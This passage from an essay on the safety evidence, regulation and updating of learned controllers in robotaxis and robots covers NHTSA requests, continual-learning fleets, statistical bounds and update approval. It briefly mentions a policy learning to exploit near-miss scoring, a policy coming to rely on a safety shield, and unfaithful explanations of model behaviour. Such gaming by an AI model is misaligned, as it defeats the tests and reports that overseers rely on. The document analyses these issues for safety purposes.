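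The order covers crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone generally falls outside it. This is probably one reason a television report prompted the federal investigation, although Waymo's monitoring had detected an event on the day of the Atlanta incident.

NHTSA can demand much more once an investigation is open. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of each incident, synchronised with the paths the car had planned and those it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible violation. If the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. The penalty for not answering can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

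This comes close to legally requiring an explanation of a controller's behaviour, but it sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful. A company could satisfy the wording with an account that fits the video but gets the cause wrong. Asking for the result of a rerun with the supposed cause removed would make such an error much easier to catch.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that records the time whenever the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. In a crash like Cruise's, such a record would show that the car had detected an impact and then begun to pull over, but not that the software had placed the impact on the wrong side of the car, which was the information Exponent needed. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so they did not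 cover either company's cars there.

The European Union's AI Act does not directly require carmakers to log or explain what a controller does. The Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs, enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and effective human oversight, but it exempts products that fall under certain older safety laws, including cars, from most of these duties. The European Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes future approval rules for vehicles. Where the duties do apply directly, a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

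The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as rejecting a loan application. This right would not entitle a pedestrian to learn why a car had failed to brake.

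## Controllers that keep changing after deployment

If Waymo's diagnosis is right, its cars began driving around stopped school buses because a routine release changed how they predicted other road users. Any school-bus test results from the previous release did not apply to the new one. Evidence about a controller is specific to one version and one set of conditions, and both tend to change after deployment.

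### Four kinds of change

The world can change while the controller stays the same. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that developers trained in advance and then held fixed while it controlled balloons in the stratosphere. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one task has this problem, because its joints wear and its accuracy slowly drifts.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In virtual drift, new situations appear but the right responses to old ones stay the same, as when a robotaxi service expands to a city with trams. In real drift, the right response to a familiar situation changes, as when a city bans right turns on red. Old tests remain valid after virtual drift, though they no longer cover every situation. After real drift, some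 old tests count the wrong behaviour as correct.

Developers can also replace the controller from time to time. Robotaxi companies send new software to their fleets, and *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle of data collection, training and redeployment for the robot policy π*0.6.

A controller can adapt within a single run even if its parameters stay fixed. In 2019, OpenAI solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand controlled by a network with a memory. Its contents depended on what had happened so far in the run, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements early and late in a run. Short tests that reset the memory each time can miss a fault that appears only after an hour of operation.

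Finally, a controller can learn continuously from experience. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Continuous learning is not sharply distinct from periodic updating, because the updates can be frequent. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model, collect people's responses and prepare the next update.

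### Robots that train on their own work

Wang and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots restock shelves, make tea and pack shoes while a central computer trained the policy they all shared. The computer sent out a new version every 50 training steps, and people took over when a robot needed correcting. In four hours the fleet collected about 60 hours of data, and the average score over eight tasks reached 0.95. On the four longest tasks, the score was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for a version trained only on earlier recordings. (These tasks gave partial credit for each step, so the scores are not success rates.)

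*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a policy that kept learning from the runs of a fleet of up to 96 robots. Once the policy had been trained on demonstrations and corrections, people only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. The policy then learned by imitating its own successful runs. When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds from just before the end, searched the successful runs for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in training. On a task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

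With a fleet of eight robots, learning from experience made the policies for packing the phone and assembling a stool worse than the ones they started from. With 16 robots, phone packing reached 86.7%, but only 64.2% when the researchers turned off the search for similar moments and sampled the successful runs evenly. A robot that imitates only its own successes can therefore get worse, and engineers need a separate test to detect this.

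Continuous training also makes failures harder to investigate. Different robots may be running different versions of the policy at once, so logs have to record which version was controlling each robot. Faults in the computer system can also corrupt the training data. If a robot's control process crashes, an action meant for the old process could reach its replacement, and the policy would learn from an action paired with the wrong camera images. The 96-robot system labels its messages to prevent this, which was necessary because a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average.

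### Should a deployed controller ever stop learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that a controller usually shouldn't stop learning once it is deployed. They assume that the world is too complicated for any controller to represent fully or for any period of training to cover, so no achievable policy is best in every situation. The world also keeps changing as the controller acts on it, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and new situations arise. They conclude that if a reward signal is still available, a controller that uses it will do better than one that ignores it. They exclude cases where a fixed policy is already the best possible, such as a program that has solved checkers.

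Their production examples show that this can work. Online learning cut the number of suggestions Cursor Tab displayed by 21% and raised the share that programmers accepted by 28%. Lyft's system brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. But a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a bad match usually delays a passenger by only a few minutes. Feedback is also plentiful, since Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. A car that injured people at the same rate as human drivers would get feedback about an injury roughly once in 1.3 million miles. Near misses are more common, but engineers would have to decide how to score them, and a policy might learn to exploit the scoring.

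The main safety objection to continued learning is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly and learn how it fails, but further learning could invalidate those results. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not a safe alternative, because it either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They recommend monitoring the controller continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready.

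This reply is a convincing argument against freezing a controller forever, but a much weaker one against pausing to test each new version. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system decides when to retrain, and object mainly to people making that decision. For a car or a surgical robot, the human decision is valuable because it gives somebody a chance to examine the new version before it can hurt anyone. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments that alternated between matching methods in live service before using the new one worldwide.

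### What happens to the old evidence

Brake wear doesn't change the network, so a heatmap of a recorded image will look the same as before. But a proof that the car stops in time may assume that it can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the car can now brake at only 5, it needs 18 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour instead of 15, and the proof no longer applies.

After a software update, the equations for the brakes still hold, but the proof covers only the old parameters. The old heatmaps may also be out of date, as the differences between copies of Afifi's delivery policies suggest.

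Whether a named feature or a probe remains valid after further training depends on which part of the network changed. Wang and colleagues froze the vision-language part of their policy during online learning and trained only the action expert. The same image and instruction therefore produce the same activations in the frozen part, and a probe there will decode an object's position as well as before. But the action expert may have stopped using that information, which the probe would not detect.

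Alarm thresholds have a similar problem, since engineers set them using successful runs of the old policy. An update that makes the robot's plans more variable will push false alarms above the promised rate, while one that makes them less variable may leave more failures below the threshold. Restoring a 5% bound on false alarms takes at least 19 new successful runs, or about an hour for one robot at three minutes a run. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the policy's image encoder so that they could compare old and new runs on the same scale. A novelty monitor built on such a copy would produce comparable scores before and after an update, but it would no longer measure what is unfamiliar to the current policy.

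### A million clean runs and a bound of 3 in 10,000

Suppose evidence from earlier releases doesn't count toward a new one, and a company replaces each release after 10,000 runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate of each release could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. After 100 releases, the fleet has completed a million runs without a failure, which would lower the bound to 3 in a million if the controller had never changed. But the bound for the latest release is still 3 in 10,000 after its own 10,000 runs, and a new release has almost no record.

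The million runs do limit the average. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of release $i$, the probability of such a clean record is about

$$e^{-10{,}000\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{100})}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 shows that the rates add up to at most 3 in 10,000, an average of at most 3 in a million per release. But a single bad release could account for the entire sum.

To draw any conclusion about the next release, the company has to assume that it comes from the same process as the others. It can then treat each release as one trial. After 100 trials without a failure, up to 3% of releases could still be bad enough to fail within 10,000 runs. These trials are evidence about the company's engineering, and that evidence becomes weaker whenever the company changes how it trains or tests.

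More frequent updates make the problem worse because each version drives fewer miles before it is replaced. If Waymo released new versions on Cursor Tab's two-hour cycle, each would drive about 24,000 miles at Waymo's late-2025 mileage, far short of the 4 million injury-free miles needed for a comparison with human drivers.

Some old runs can still count as tests of the new controller. Suppose engineers feed it the sensor data from an old run, and it chooses the same action at every step. If it does not choose at random, it would have produced the same run, because the same actions would have led to the same sensor data. If this holds for 9,000 of the 10,000 runs, the engineers have to recreate only the conditions of the other 1,000. They cannot skip these, because the update changed what the controller does in them. If there are no failures in the new runs either, the bound is again 3 in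 10,000. This argument fails if the new controller trained on those same 10,000 runs, as a robot that learns from its own work might.

### A proof with room for updates

Retrained networks rarely output exactly the same numbers, but a proof that tolerates small differences can carry over from one release to the next, just as it could from a decision tree to the network it copies. Consider again the car that approaches at 13.4 metres a second and has 18.3 metres left to brake once its sensors have responded. It needs to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared or more. Suppose the old controller $\pi_{\text{old}}$ brakes at 6, and engineers prove that the car would still stop in time if the braking differed from this by up to $m = 1$ at any moment. The same proof then covers any new controller for which

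$$|\pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(x)| \le m \quad\text{for every state } x,$$

because any run of the new controller is also a run of the old one with errors that the proof already allowed. In the worst case, the car brakes at 5 and stops after 18.0 metres, 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

Each update has to be compared with the version in the proof, not with the previous release. Suppose three successive updates each weaken the braking by 0.4. Each change is well within the margin when compared with the previous release, but together they reduce the braking to 4.8, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 2 metres a second.

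As with the tree, the hard part is bounding the difference in every state. For small networks, a verifier could treat the difference between the two controllers as a single network and bound its output. For large networks, engineers could run both controllers in the car and limit the new one's action to within $m$ of the old one's. This keeps the guarantee no matter what the new controller has learned, but it takes more computing power and restricts how much the new controller can improve on the old one.

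Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit a controller's parameters instead of its actions. They compute a region of parameter values in which every network meets a requirement. Any training method can then propose an update, and the software moves the result back into the region if it falls outside.

For example, return to the small network that sets the braking from the pedestrian's distance $d$, and let its two weights vary:

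$$b = 6 - w_1\max(0, d-5) + w_2\max(0, d-15),$$

where both weights start at 0.3. If the requirement is $b \ge 3$, there is no room for change, because raising $w_1$ even slightly breaks it at 15 metres. If the requirement is $b \ge 2$ for distances up to 25 metres, both weights can move by up to 1/30 in either direction. The worst case is at 25 metres, where $w_1 = 0.333$ and $w_2 = 0.267$ give $6 - 6.67 + 2.67 = 2$.

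The method matched or beat standard methods for preventing forgetting on image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages. None of these tests involved a controller. The requirement was average accuracy on an earlier task, which a network can meet while getting individual cases wrong. A car would need a requirement that covered whole runs. The researchers also estimated the accuracy from a sample, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. Updates have less room as requirements accumulate, because each update has to stay in the overlap of all their regions.

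### Do explanations keep up?

An update can leave a model's accuracy unchanged and still alter what the model relies on. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies this problem, known as explanation drift, in image classifiers that learn new categories one after another. In earlier work by Ebrahimi and colleagues, such classifiers stayed accurate while their heatmaps moved, for example from a bird's beak to the leaves behind it.

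One remedy is to save the old heatmaps and penalise the model for departing from them in later training. Elisha and colleagues point out that if the model already relied on the leaves when the heatmap was saved, this training will keep it relying on them. Their method takes its targets from outside the model. A language model lists visible features of each category, such as "curved beak", another program finds them in the image, and training rewards heatmaps that concentrate there. The method beat nearly 20 others on accuracy, forgetting and performance on unusual images. The result on unusual images is probably the most important, because a network that learned to produce better-looking heatmaps without relying on the right features would not improve on those images.

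A driving policy could plausibly drift in the same way, responding less to pedestrians and more to brake lights, without any change in its displacement error. Fixed targets would be harder to choose for a car, since a traffic light matters only before the junction. Engineers could check for drift more directly by running the same edited scenes through every release and testing whether removing the pedestrian changes the policy's output less than it did before.

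Stated reasons might keep up with changes better, at least when the same network produces both the reasons and the behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026). They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then used these records to train it to predict this about itself. A penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway, so some of the records no longer described the model correctly. Where the records and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. On two other tasks, the figures were 82% and 63%.

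The explanations also covered behaviour that was not in the explanation training. After the researchers taught the model to answer a set of nonsense questions, it correctly described the hint's effect for 90.5% of them. A copy without the nonsense training predicted that model's behaviour no better than chance.

The effect depends on how the model is trained. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong, the effect appeared when 70% were correct but not when 60% were. That threshold is probably not general, because training on a different model's explanations still produced the effect, even though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions.

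There are good reasons to doubt that this would transfer to today's robots and cars. In Qwen, activation changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation ($r = 0.89$), which suggests the two share much of their computation. In Alpamayo, separate networks produce the text and the path, and reinforcement learning sometimes improved the path without improving the text. Wang and colleagues' training method would make such a gap unavoidable if the frozen part of their policy wrote out reasons, because that part would keep giving the same reasons for the same scene however much the robot's movements changed. The language-model tests also covered one known cue at a time, while a car may brake for several reasons at once.

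Another approach is to make the part that changes readable. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes WorldCloner, an agent that keeps a list of rules about its surroundings, such as which key opens a door. When events contradict a rule, the agent revises it, and an engineer can read exactly what changed. The agent then uses the new rules to simulate practice runs. In small grid worlds, WorldCloner found a newly safe shortcut across lava that Dreamer, an agent with a neural model of the world, never found. But Dreamer adapted faster when a different key began to open the door. WorldCloner's rules also describe only the world, and the policy that chooses its actions is still a neural network.

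### Testing and releasing an update

A fixed shield depends only on its model of the world, so it stays valid when the policy changes. It can become invalid when the brakes wear or when the perception network that estimates the distance to pedestrians is updated. A policy that keeps learning may also come to depend on the shield. If the shield always brakes in time, the reward may never train the policy to brake. Engineers can detect this dependence by counting how often the shield intervenes, and discourage it by penalising the policy each time.

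Regression suites, which are fixed sets of tests that every release has to pass, are good at catching old faults that return, but they become less reliable the more often a company uses them. A controller with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. If a team tries 20 such controllers, each on its own set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the team instead reuses the same 300 tests, developers gradually fit the controller to them, so some tests have to be new for each release.

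Before a release, engineers can run the new controller alongside the old one without letting it act. This takes little effort and reveals where the two disagree, but the test is open-loop, so it doesn't show how the new controller's actions would change what happens next. Alternating between the two in live service, as Lyft did, measures the full effect, but doing this with a driving controller would expose people on the road to the new version.

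A staged release limits that exposure. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, and each robot in a fleet of 1,000 does 20 runs a day. If every robot gets the update at once, there will be about 20 failures a day. If only ten robots get it, there will be about one failure every five days, with a 94% chance of seeing at least one within two weeks. If a controller changes every two hours, there is no time to test each version this way.

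If something goes wrong, the company can roll back to the previous version. The evidence tied to the old parameters then applies again, as long as conditions have not changed. A fallback policy that nobody has tested for a year may no longer be safe. Rolling back also requires someone to recognise the fault, which can happen after the first incident is detected, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

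### Rules on approving updates

According to a UN vehicle-forum document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, regulated car safety systems do not learn continuously on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again. The manufacturer then installs it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates.

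In June 2026 the same forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to safety audits throughout its life and monitor its performance continuously. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the same rules to a separate agreement, which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals.

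According to the forum's session reports, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. This probably suits changing software better, since a pass applies only to the version tested. But the details on updates are unfinished. In May 2026, the expert group's list of future work on the same site still included "system updates and thresholds", presumably meaning how large a change must be to need a new approval. The group's successor is due to meet in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems, in which a learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving.

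Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after release does not need a new conformity assessment for a change that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, this provision does not apply yet and will mostly not cover cars. Fully automated cars have separate approval rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

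US medical-device rules already use the same idea. The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one, but other significant changes may still require one. Such a plan could suit a surgical robot that receives occasional updates. If a robot learns every day, nobody can list the changes in advance, so the plan would have to limit them, for example by capping how far the robot's actions may differ from those of the approved version.

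Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that looked at devices from 2023 to 2025. RAPS covers the letter in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.
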